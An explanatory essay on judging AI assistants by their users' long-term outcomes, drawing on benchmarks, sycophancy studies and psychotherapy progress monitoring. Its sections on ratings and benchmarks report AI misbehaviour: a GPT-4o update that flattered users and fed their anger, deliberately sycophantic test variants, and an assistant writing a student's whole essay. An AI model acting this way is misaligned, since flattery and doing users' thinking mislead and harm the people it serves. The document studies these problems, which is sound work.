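# Evaluating AI assistants by what happens to their users over time

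## Judging an assistant by its answers or by its users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft text and hold conversations. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Before a company releases a new version, its staff test it, nearly always by checking whether what it writes is correct, whether it is safe, and whether people prefer it to another answer. Response evaluation means judging an assistant by its answers or conversations.

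The alternative is to look at the people who use the assistant. A user outcome is a state of someone's life or abilities that a researcher measures apart from the conversation, such as how lonely they feel, how well they program without help, or how much they earn. Several groups of researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 that developers should also judge assistants by user outcomes over weeks and months. Psychotherapists have more experience with this idea than anyone in computing, since some have tracked their patients' progress with short, regular questionnaires for about 25 years.

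### Benchmarks, graders and ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. If a task has one right answer, a simple program can do the scoring. If it has none, as with advice to someone whose marriage is failing, developers often use a second language model, called a grader or judge. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) includes the full instructions for one such grader, a version of GPT-4.1. The grader reads a question and all of the assistant's replies, writes a paragraph of reasoning, and ends with a number from 0 to 5. Part of its task is to consider how far the replies would help the user reach the right answer, which it has to estimate without seeing any of the user's own messages.

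Some benchmarks now focus directly on users' welfare. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, assembled 809 pass-or-fail criteria for behaviour that supports or undermines well-being. One language model plays a user for six turns, the assistant under test replies, and a third model judges the assistant's behaviour. Across ten assistants and 48,540 conversations, the assistants showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In one conversation, a simulated student who was short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, and after some pressing the assistant supplied the entire essay. The benchmark counts this as a fault because the assistant did the student's thinking, but with a simulated student it cannot measure any effect on learning. Archiwaranguprok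 and colleagues acknowledge that they measure proxies, and that an assistant can pass a test of supporting independence without its users becoming more independent. Their judge model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed. This supports the model's reading of transcripts, but it is not evidence of effects on users, because the experts were also judging transcripts.

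OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's checks before a release: automated tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small share of users. In the trial, the company counts thumbs up and thumbs down, asks users to choose between two answers, and tracks how much they use the new version. In April 2025, an update to the model GPT-4o did well on the automated tests and users in the trial liked it, though a few expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulses. A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to a reply, and training on such ratings can favour agreeable answers over good ones.

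Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far users' approval can differ from other measures of an assistant. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, meaning agreeable and flattering. When a user kept pushing a wrong answer in a benchmark test, the accuracy-first version answered correctly 81.9% of the time, the plain version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. In a separate task, 198 participants revised two emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. With about fifty people per version, though, the study was likely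 to detect only a fairly large difference in email quality.

### From the model alone to a person using it

The clearest evidence that a model can answer well without helping its users comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults short medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be present and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the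 people using the models.

Part of the loss happened in conversation, where the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73% of the time, and part afterwards, when people often left that condition out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) traces the problem to the way benchmark cases are made. Someone has already decided which facts matter and written them up before the model sees the case. With real patients, doctors do that work by taking a history. A benchmark that starts from a finished case summary skips this stage, where most diagnoses are made. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

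Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which newer models have long since overtaken, and their participants acted out an illness in a single sitting. A model that asks better questions might close much of the gap. The study's findings about measurement are harder to dismiss. Scores on exam questions about the same medical topics were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. Simulated patients did better than real people and only weakly predicted their results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes more generally that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that understanding the risks requires examining how different people use a system and what happens as a result.

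### Ten mentions of low mood

None of these studies lasted longer than a session or so. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with several authors at Google, argues that safety tests have to take account of the time between messages as well as their content. It gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions fall within one conversation, the user may be curious or exploring the subject. Ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a lasting and more dangerous pattern, even though the amount of text is about the same.

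The example is a thought experiment, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper as a whole. Software that kept the date of each message could tell these two users apart without asking them anything, but it could not tell which of them was getting worse. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, writing largely from psychiatry, argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two people can write similar words in very different states, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Someone can also deteriorate while every message looks harmless, by losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively or withdrawing from friends. Morrin and colleagues would therefore ask people directly, after a conversation, how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly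 they want to continue, and then find out how they slept.

Two other papers describe what graders miss when they judge answers one at a time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant adapts to the explanations the user accepts. They present this as an illustration and do not claim that it is common. They conclude that a sample of acceptable answers does not show that prolonged use is safe. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that timing matters. Sound advice can come before a person is ready for it or long after it would have helped, and if support never comes, graders have no answer to mark down.

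Calls for interactive evaluation, which follows an exchange between a person and an assistant as it develops, go back at least to 2025. They rest on a distinction between harms in the text and harms in the person. A grader can identify a racist insult by reading the text, but dependence on an assistant exists only in the person, so a test for it needs evidence that certain patterns in the text change people. Experiments with people can supply that evidence, and developers can then look for the same patterns with cheap automated tests. On this view, outcome studies would support response evaluation by showing which of its measures deserve trust.

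Mitchell and colleagues want to go further. They ask for measures of how people's behaviour changes through use, datasets that follow the same people over long periods, and training methods that use such measurements to steer assistants away from long-term harm. As a starting point for the measures, they survey existing questionnaires on loneliness, dependence, mental effort and well-being. They treat the assistant as an intervention, somewhat as a medical researcher treats a drug, and object to giving the model personality tests. They would also like software to estimate a user's state from the text of the conversation, which would be inexpensive and cover everybody. Morrin and colleagues' objection applies to such an estimate, because it is still a judgement of the conversation until someone has checked it against the person. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a user's silence about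 a symptom does not show that the symptom is absent.

### What it takes to measure an outcome

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, offer a formula. They define the utility of an AI system as the change in what a person can do because of it:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ stands for a person's capability in pursuit of a particular goal, in a particular setting and at a particular time. It is a list of indicators rather than a single score because an average can hide a loss in one of them. The "before" term can mean either what the person can do today without the assistant or what she could do before she had it. Take a programmer who could fix six bugs in ten before she had an assistant, and who a year later fixes nine with it and five without it. Compared with her unaided work today, the assistant adds four bugs in ten, but her unaided work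 has fallen by one in ten since last year. A company that reports only the gain of four leaves out that loss.

Mondal and Bhardwaj support their case with 28 examples in which good scores did not match real usefulness. Some, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm, involve no language model, and a collection of failures cannot show how often high scores and good outcomes go together. The subtraction also counts everything else that happened during the year as the assistant's effect.

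This difficulty is called confounding, a link between use and outcome that arises because something else affects both. Perhaps the programmer's employer moved her to an unfamiliar project, so she leaned on the assistant more and also fixed fewer bugs alone. The assistant would then look harmful even though it had done no harm. The outcome can also affect use, as Li and colleagues point out. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led to the use, or both.

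Researchers usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size, written $d$. It is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose assistant users average 42 on a loneliness questionnaire, non-users average 40, and the standard deviation is 10. Then $d = (42 - 40)/10 = 0.2$, which psychologists conventionally call small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of users are lonelier than the average non-user, compared with 50% if there were no difference. We can infer little about any one person from an effect of that size, but it could matter a good deal across a hundred million people.

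Attrition is the loss of participants or answers between the first measurement and the last. Imagine 100 people who rate their mood out of ten. Eighty give a 6 and twenty give a 3, for an average of 5.4. Two months later nobody's mood has changed, but the twenty unhappy people have stopped replying. The average is now 6.0, so the group seems to have improved.

### Research, alarms and targets

People may propose collecting outcome data for any of three purposes, and an argument for one does not apply to the others.

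Research into effects measures what an assistant does to people in general. It needs a comparison group, ideally one formed by chance. Because it can work with group averages, it can use a questionnaire too rough to trust for a single person, and no one has to respond to individual scores as they come in unless a participant is in danger. Its weakness is that such studies are scarce and tend to test old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, classified 11,628 publications on language models in medicine and found that 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old. They attribute this lag mainly to researchers' choice of discontinued models, which is easier to change than the length of a trial. The data do not favour slow research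 as the explanation, since trials of model families still under development lagged no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials.

Monitoring uses the same kind of data to raise an alarm about one person now. It requires a score that is accurate for individuals and someone to respond, but not a causal estimate, because someone who is getting worse needs attention whatever the reason. Rare events make this hard. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are seriously deteriorating, and an alarm catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. Of the 585 alarms, 495 will be false. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a form of monitoring in which software would change an assistant's instructions, or switch on safeguards, once signs of danger in a user's conversations pass a threshold.

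A target attaches a reward to the outcome. For a therapist or a company, the reward could be money. For a language model, it would be a number that training increases, and Mitchell and colleagues propose turning long-term measurements into such feedback or constraints. This use has the strictest data requirements. The measure has to reflect what the assistant caused, or training will reward the assistant for having users who were already cheerful. It also has to keep its meaning while a powerful optimiser pushes it upward. A questionnaire good enough for research may fail to meet either requirement.

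Psychotherapy is a useful comparison because it too consists largely of conversation, its results appear outside the sessions, and its outcome scores have been put to all three uses. Researchers have compared patients' scores in trials, clinics have reported them to therapists during treatment as a warning, and some health services have tied payment to them. Morrin and colleagues already borrow from its research methods. In studies of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people talk themselves into a change, researchers use software to label moments in a transcript, such as a client's arguments for changing, and then relate those moments to what the client later does. A developer would need something close to this to connect an assistant's replies with what happens to its users.

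The two settings also differ. A patient arrives with a complaint that both sides agree to work on, and the therapist can look at the scores. Someone who opens an assistant may want a recipe, a tax rule and some comfort in the same evening, and usually no professional is tracking how they do. The comparison fits best where people use an assistant for emotional support. For someone who uses it to write spreadsheet formulas, a test of unaided skill would be more relevant than a mood questionnaire.

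## How therapists track whether patients improve

Most psychotherapy research compares the average results of different treatments. This helps in choosing a therapy, but a therapist also needs to know whether it is working for a particular patient. In *Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, Howard and colleagues (1996) proposed "patient-focused research", which follows one person's progress during treatment. They wanted therapists to measure progress with standard questionnaires and adjust the treatment based on the results.

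Michael Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, came to a similar idea through a consulting job. A large company that managed mental health care wanted to know how its patients were doing, and hoped to save money by having its case managers look only at those who were not responding to treatment. Lambert (2015) recalls in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* that work on a suitable questionnaire began in 1992. He is a partner in the company that sells it, and much of the early evidence comes from his own group.

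Routine outcome monitoring means giving patients the same short questionnaire at regular intervals to see whether they improve. Psychologists call it progress feedback when the therapist, the patient or both see the scores during treatment. Feedback-informed treatment is therapy organised around that feedback. *The effects of providing therapists with feedback on patient progress during psychotherapy* (Lambert, Whipple and colleagues, 2001) reported the first controlled trial, which divided 609 patients into four groups, two with feedback to the therapist and two without. Among patients whose scores predicted failure, feedback doubled the share who improved and cut the share who got worse by two thirds. Patients who were doing well needed fewer sessions when their therapists had feedback, with equally good results. However, only 66 of the 609 patients were predicted failures, and later trials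 have found smaller average benefits.

### The questionnaire

Lambert's questionnaire is the Outcome Questionnaire-45, or OQ-45. Patients spend about five minutes on it before each session. It has 45 statements about the past week, such as "I feel blue", and the patient marks how often each one was true, from never (0 points) to almost always (4 points). The scoring is reversed for the nine positive statements, such as "I am a happy person". The total ranges from 0 to 180, and a higher score is worse.

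The statements cover symptoms (mainly of depression and anxiety), relationships, functioning at work, school or home, and general well-being. This breadth lets a clinic use one questionnaire for everybody, whatever their diagnosis. Two large studies checked that the answers change during treatment and stay fairly stable in people who are not being treated. A personality test would be unsuitable because it is designed to measure traits that do not change from month to month.

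A score is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Lambert's group found an average of 45.19 among 815 American adults who were not in treatment, with a standard deviation of 18.57. Among 1,185 patients in outpatient clinics and private practices, the average was 80.98 and the standard deviation 24.82. The group counts a score of 63 or less as normal because it lies within one standard deviation of the untreated average. Lambert acknowledges that the scores depend on what patients choose to report.

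### How large a change has to be

Suppose a patient scores 81 at her first session and 74 a month later. She may be slightly better, or she may have answered a few questions differently for no particular reason. Reliable change is a change in score larger than measurement error alone would plausibly produce. The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the usual formula for it in 1991:

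$$RC = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{S_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad S_{\text{diff}} = SD\,\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two scores and $SD$ is the standard deviation. The reliability $r$ runs from 0, for a questionnaire that measures nothing but noise, to 1, for one without error. The 2 is there because both scores contain error. If the patient has not really changed, $RC$ will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a reliable change has to exceed $1.96 \times S_{\text{diff}}$. With the standard deviation of untreated adults and the published reliability of 0.93, the threshold for the OQ-45 is

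$$1.96 \times 18.57 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.93)} = 1.96 \times 6.95 \approx 13.6$$

The published threshold for reliable change is 14 points, so a patient who goes from 81 to 74 counts as unchanged. If her score falls to 65, she has reliably improved. If it falls to 60, she has recovered, because she has improved by at least 14 points and her score is now in the normal range. If it rises to 95 or higher, she has deteriorated.

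The threshold depends on what counts as error. The 0.93 is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer different questions on a single occasion. The OQ-45 also has a test-retest reliability of 0.84, the correlation between the scores of the same untreated people three weeks apart. Using 0.84 raises the threshold to 20.6 points, because ordinary changes over three weeks then count as error too. Using the outpatients' larger standard deviation with the original 0.93 gives 18.2. Lambert defends 14 on the grounds that a comparison of several formulas found this one neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

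If changes in OQ-45 scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.84 implies that about 9% of untreated adults will get worse by 14 points or more over three weeks because of ordinary ups and downs in their lives. A company that gave the questionnaire to a million users of an AI assistant twice, three weeks apart, could therefore expect to classify about 90,000 of them as having deteriorated, even if the assistant had no effect on anyone.

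### The expected curve and the alarm

Treatment can also fail because the patient stays the same. To detect this, the OQ software compares each patient with earlier patients who were about equally distressed at the start. Lambert describes in *Presidential address* (2007) how his group built the comparison from the records of 11,492 people treated in university counselling centres, employee assistance programmes, outpatient clinics and private practices. They sorted these people by first score into 50 bands of at least 220 people and used a statistical model to estimate how scores in each band usually changed from session to session. Patients tend to improve fastest at the beginning, so the expected curve falls steeply and then flattens. The group then calculated limits around each curve to identify the 15% and the 10% of patients who were furthest off course.

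As an invented example, suppose patients who start at 80 have an expected score of $80 - 6\ln(s)$ at session $s$, and the software raises an alarm when a patient scores more than 14 points above that. At session 4 the expected score is about 72, so the limit is about 86. A patient who scores 88 sets off the alarm, although she is only 8 points worse than when she started. If she scored 80 at every session instead, she would set it off at session 11 without getting worse.

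In the real system, the therapist sees a coloured message. Green means the patient is progressing about as expected, and blue means she is doing much better. Yellow means her score has crossed the 15% limit, and red means it has also crossed the 10% limit. Patients with a yellow or red message are not on track, meaning their scores are worse than expected for someone with the same starting score. Because patients can cross a limit at any session, the share who ever cross one is larger than 10 or 15%. *Top 10 Things Learned After Two Decades of Tracking Client Treatment Progress* (Lambert, 2016) reports that this share ranged from about 18% to more than 40%, depending on the clinic.

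Most of these alarms are false, at least as predictions that a patient will end treatment worse off. In Lambert's summary of six studies, the system typically gave a warning for 88% of the patients who went on to deteriorate, but only about one warning in five was followed by deterioration. Of the patients who never had a warning, 98% avoided deterioration, compared with about 92% of patients overall. False alarms are acceptable in therapy because each one takes only a few minutes of the therapist's attention and perhaps one more questionnaire. They would be harder to accept if every alarm led to a hospital admission or a locked account.

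A clinic could use a simpler rule and warn the therapist whenever a patient is 14 points worse than at the start. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring*, Barkham, de Jong and colleagues (2023) call this a rational method, because someone reasons out the cut-off in advance. They call methods based on earlier patients' records empirical. Newer empirical systems compare each patient with her nearest neighbours, the earlier patients most like her in several respects, instead of using fixed bands. One of these, the German Trier Treatment Navigator, sets a warning limit that differs between patients and changes during treatment. Other systems use more than the total score. *Beyond total scores* (2025) reports on 20 machine-learning algorithms that used 1,277 patients' answers to individual questions to predict who would drop out or not respond to treatment.

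All these methods assume that people should be improving, as average scores do in the first weeks of therapy. Nobody would expect the average user of an AI assistant to grow steadily less lonely or anxious, so a developer copying the alarm would first have to decide what "on track" means for its users.

### What therapists notice on their own

Therapists would not need to track outcomes this way if they could see for themselves which clients were getting worse. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), Hannan, Lambert and colleagues tested whether therapists could do this. After every session for three weeks, 40 therapists at a university counselling centre, half of them trainees, said whether the client was worse off that day than at the start of treatment, and whether the client would end treatment worse off than at the start. The therapists knew they were competing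 against a statistical method. They also knew how the researchers defined deterioration and that about 8% of clients were likely to deteriorate, but they could not see the clients' OQ-45 scores.

Of 550 clients, 40 deteriorated. The therapists predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one, and a trainee made that correct prediction. The statistical method identified far more of the 40, but accounts differ on how many. The original abstract gives 85% by the third session and 100% by the end of treatment, while Lambert has given 77% in one article and 36 of the 40 in another.

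The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Because deterioration is rare, the therapists' predictions were correct for 509 of the 550 clients, or 93%. The statistical method found many more of the clients who deteriorated, but it also raised many false alarms, while the therapists raised hardly any. The method also had an advantage because it used earlier OQ-45 scores to predict later ones, and the researchers defined deterioration by the OQ-45. Lambert concedes that using several measures of the final outcome would have been a better test. Still, the therapists had correctly recognised that 16 clients were worse than at the start, and their predictions would have been much better if they had treated this as a warning sign.

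The therapists in Hannan's study at least knew to look for deterioration. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) looked at what therapists noticed in ordinary practice. At another university counselling centre, they found 70 sessions where the client's OQ-45 score beforehand was at least 14 points worse than at the start of therapy, and read the notes the therapist wrote afterwards. Only 15 of the notes mentioned that the client was worse, while two recorded an improvement and 41 gave no indication of progress. The researchers then looked at 41 sessions where the score had worsened by at least 30 points since the previous session, and found that the notes for 13 of them mentioned a deterioration. Therapists may notice a deterioration without writing it down, but one would hope they would record one this large more than a third of the time.

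Therapists also think highly of their own results. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012) surveyed 129 American therapists in private practice for *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*. On average, the therapists placed their own skill at the 80th percentile of their profession, and none placed themselves below the 50th. They believed, on average, that 77% of their clients improved and under 4% got worse, and nearly half said that none got worse. (Several later articles, including some of Lambert's, give 85% instead of 77%.) In a study of about 6,000 patients in routine care, around a third improved and 8% got worse.

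The ratings of skill cannot all be right if the sample resembles the profession. The gap in improvement rates is harder to interpret, because Walfish and colleagues had no data on how these therapists' own clients did. They also asked about "significant symptom reduction", which a therapist may see in a client whose score has fallen by less than 14 points. Only 26% of the therapists they contacted replied, and Barkham and colleagues suspect that those with good results were more willing to reply. A partial replication in Britain found a lower figure of 65%. Hannan's study gives a cleaner comparison because it covered the same clients. The therapists estimated that 91% would do well, and 40% did according to the questionnaire.

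Lambert offers several explanations for what therapists miss. They rarely find out how their patients have done, so they have little chance to correct their impressions. An hour is too short to ask about every part of a patient's life and still do any therapy. Patients also hide things. In one study, clients watched recordings of their own sessions, described what they had been thinking, and revealed that they had deliberately concealed negative reactions from their therapists. If trained therapists miss this much in person, Morrin and colleagues have good reason to doubt that anyone can judge a person's state from a transcript.

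### After an alarm

An alarm signals that something is wrong but does not identify the problem. Therapists who must decide for themselves what to do do not always respond in any obvious way. Hatfield and colleagues found 21 notes that mentioned the deterioration or recorded the OQ-45 score. Seven of these described only what was discussed in the session, five recorded a decision to carry on as before, and five recorded a referral for medication. In one, the therapist had explored the deterioration with the client.

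Lambert's group therefore added clinical support tools, which the therapist uses only with patients who are not on track. The patient first fills in another questionnaire, the 40-item Assessment for Signal Clients, which covers the relationship with the therapist, motivation, support from friends and family, and recent life events. The therapist sees a result for each area, along with the individual answers that suggest a problem. For example, a therapist can act the same day on a low rating for "My therapist seems glad to see me." The therapist then uses a decision tree to work through possible causes, including a wrong diagnosis or a need for medication, and consults an accompanying list of suggestions. About a third of patients who are not on track have problems with the therapy itself, a third have problems outside it, and a third have both.

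Lambert describes a student who kept asking her therapist, an older man, for his opinion on wedding dresses. The therapist took this as a way of avoiding her fears about marriage. Then her progress went off track, and the second questionnaire showed that she lacked support from the people around her. The therapist realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé and that her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. She was asking him about dresses because she could not ask her mother. He suggested a session with the parents.

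Barkham and colleagues describe a full course of treatment, based on a real patient whose details they changed. Samira, aged 22, had post-traumatic stress disorder after a violent attack in her home, and had begun to clean compulsively. Before each session she filled in the GAD-7, a seven-question measure of anxiety. Her score fell a little at first, then rose, and crossed the limit at session 5. Her therapist showed her the chart and asked whether it matched how she felt and whether anything about the therapy was not working. Over the next sessions they worked out that cleaning and talking about the cleaning both let her avoid the memory of the attack. They agreed on a new plan, in which she cleaned less and used some of that time to write about the attack. Her anxiety fell steadily from session 13, and they ended treatment at session 20, when her score showed a reliable improvement.

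The case shows a good response to an alarm, but we cannot tell what difference the alarm made. Samira had been talking about the cleaning since her second session, and an attentive therapist might have made the connection without a chart. Her anxiety might also have eased on its own.

### Eight questions in place of 45

The other widely studied system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS), is much shorter. It consists of two four-question forms. The Outcome Rating Scale covers how the patient's life is going, in roughly the same areas as the OQ-45. The Session Rating Scale covers the patient's view of the session and of the relationship with the therapist. Scott Miller, a former student of Lambert's, had been using the OQ-45 together with a longer questionnaire about the sessions, and he and his colleagues developed the two forms as short versions of these, as Miller,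 Hubble and colleagues recount in *Beyond Measures and Monitoring*.

The Session Rating Scale is a little like the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, while the Outcome Rating Scale measures how the patient is doing. A therapist who uses both can notice when a patient enjoys every session but isn't getting better.

The two systems also differ in how patients and therapists use them. With the OQ-45, the patient answers alone before the session, on paper or a screen, and the software produces a report for the therapist within seconds. The therapist may discuss it with the patient or just keep it in mind. In some trials, patients also received a written message about their progress. With PCOMS, patients normally fill in both scales with the therapist present, which ensures that patient and therapist discuss the answers during the session, as Lambert and Shimokawa point out in *Collecting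 Client Feedback* (2011). All PCOMS patients answer questions about their relationship with the therapist, while with the OQ-45 only patients who are not on track do.

A four-question form can't show much about what has gone wrong, and when Lambert and Shimokawa wrote, nobody had checked the PCOMS thresholds for meaningful change against the OQ-45 or other measures. Patients may also find it harder to give a therapist a bad rating while she is in the room. In interviews reviewed in *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* (McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues, 2024), some patients said they had changed their answers to steer the treatment or to make a certain impression, and some wondered who else would see their answers.

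Health services can use patients' questionnaire scores to compare clinics or therapists, and sometimes to set payments. England's public talking-therapy programme requires a questionnaire at every session. Therapists in the United States, where most of the early research took place, have been slower to adopt the practice. Boswell, Hepner and colleagues report in *The Need for a Measurement-Based Care Professional Practice Guideline* that fewer than one in five mental health providers say they track patients' progress this way.

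## What outcome feedback achieves in therapy trials

A questionnaire can identify many patients who are getting worse but whose therapists would miss it, though this helps those patients only if their therapists respond effectively. Researchers test whether feedback helps by comparing patients whose therapists see the scores with patients who have the same therapy without feedback. On average, feedback helps a little, but the benefit varies widely between clinics.

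### The average effect

*Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) is the largest meta-analysis of progress feedback. It pools 58 studies, most of them randomised, with 21,699 patients in all. For nearly every study, the effect size is based on how much patients improved during treatment, so a positive $d$ means that patients with feedback improved more.

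The pooled effect on symptoms was $d = 0.15$ (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). For patients who were not on track, the effect was $d = 0.17$.

To get a sense of the size, pick one patient with feedback and one without, at random. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that the patient with feedback does better is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.106) \approx 0.54$$

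Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its average. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because the gap between two patients' scores varies more than either score alone. The chance is 54%, compared with 50% if feedback did nothing.

An effect of 0.15 is about 3.7 points on the OQ-45, using the standard deviation of Lambert's outpatients. That is well short of the 14 points that count as a reliable change in one person. But the average could mean that every patient improved by 3.7 points, or that about one in four improved reliably, by 14 points, and the rest didn't improve at all.

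Feedback also seems to keep a few more people in treatment. In the 39 studies that reported dropout, 24.5% of patients dropped out without feedback and 20.9% with it, or about one fewer dropout for every 28 patients. The pooled odds of dropping out were 1.19 times as high without feedback. This result is less certain than it looks because most studies did not distinguish patients who left therapy from patients who only stopped filling in the researchers' forms. In the randomised trials alone, the odds ratio was almost the same, at 1.18, but the confidence interval just included no effect.

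Across 26 studies of all kinds of patients, 5.4% deteriorated without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not confirm the hope, raised by Lambert's 2001 trial, that feedback would prevent treatment failures. Feedback also did not change the average number of sessions. It is unclear whether the benefit lasts, because only four studies followed patients after treatment ended, and much of their combined effect came from one trial of couples therapy.

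De Jong and colleagues defend the small effect because a questionnaire is an inexpensive addition to a treatment that already works. They also estimate that about 73% of the variation in results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a clinic that adopts feedback might see no effect or one much larger than 0.15.

### Why the reviews disagree

Five years earlier, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence under strict rules, was more negative. *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016) found insufficient evidence that feedback improves outcomes. It pooled 12 randomised trials with 3,696 patients and found an effect of 0.07 in favour of feedback, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.16. Among 923 patients who were not on track, the effect was 0.22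 and was unlikely to be due to chance.

Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber (2018) reached a more positive conclusion in *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback*, a review of 24 studies of the OQ system and PCOMS. Two thirds of the studies favoured feedback. The effect for the OQ system was 0.14 overall and 0.33 for patients not on track, rising to 0.49 for those patients when therapists also had clinical support tools. The effect for PCOMS was 0.40 overall.

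The reviews differ more in their conclusions than in their estimates. Kendrick's confidence interval includes both 0.14 and 0.15, so the Cochrane review is compatible with the effect the other two found, but it had too few patients to distinguish a small benefit from none. Single trials have this problem to a much greater degree. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial needs about 700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The median study in the 2021 meta-analysis had 184 patients altogether, giving it roughly a one in six chance. We should therefore expect a mixture of positive and null trials even if feedback worked equally well everywhere.

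The reviewers also chose different studies. Kendrick and colleagues could pool only trials that measured outcomes with the OQ-45 or PCOMS's Outcome Rating Scale, and just three small trials used the latter. The 2021 meta-analysis included 21 studies of PCOMS, which tended to report larger effects. It also included some non-randomised studies, but these do not explain its higher estimate, which rose to 0.18 without them. Kim de Jong was an author of both reviews, so their different conclusions do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

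The disagreement is larger for patients who are not on track, and it matters more there because the alarms are meant for these patients. When de Jong and colleagues re-analysed the studies that Lambert's group had selected, they got 0.36, close to Lambert's 0.33. Their own figure of 0.17 is lower because they added other systems, including PCOMS, which barely helped these patients. Fewer than half of the 58 studies reported separate results for patients not on track, and studies of the OQ system were the most likely to do so.

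Lambert's 0.49 for support tools is based partly on two trials that had no control group. The researchers gave feedback to every patient and compared them with records of people treated at the same counselling centre in earlier years. The 2018 review counted the two trials as independent although they shared these archived patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is. De Jong and colleagues merged five of the counselling centre's studies into one and found an effect of 0.36 for support tools.

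*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) compares eleven meta-analyses. One of them, by Rognstad and colleagues, covers 39 studies and 13,807 patients, and found an effect of 0.14 overall and 0.29 for patients not on track. Several selections of studies have therefore produced an overall effect of around 0.15. For patients not on track, the estimates range from 0.17 to 0.53. The highest comes from *Enhancing Treatment Outcome of Patients at Risk of Treatment Failure*, in which Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart re-analysed six studies from Lambert's own group.

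### Developers and their questionnaires

Researcher allegiance, a researcher's belief or stake in the treatment being tested, is common in this field because many trials of a feedback system have one of its developers as an author. In the 2021 meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.21 in these trials and 0.12 in the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Kendrick and colleagues found no significant difference between the five OQ-45 trials that involved Lambert and the four that did not. Even a real difference would not prove bias, because a developer who trains the therapists and chases up missing forms may get better results by helping the clinic use the system properly.

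The choice of outcome measure is a more serious concern. In most trials, including 13 of Kendrick's 17, researchers judged whether the treatment worked using the same questionnaire that the therapist saw during treatment. The average effect was 0.19 when they relied on that questionnaire, but 0.08, with a confidence interval that reached zero, when they added a separate outcome measure. At 0.08, a patient with feedback does better than a patient without it 52% of the time.

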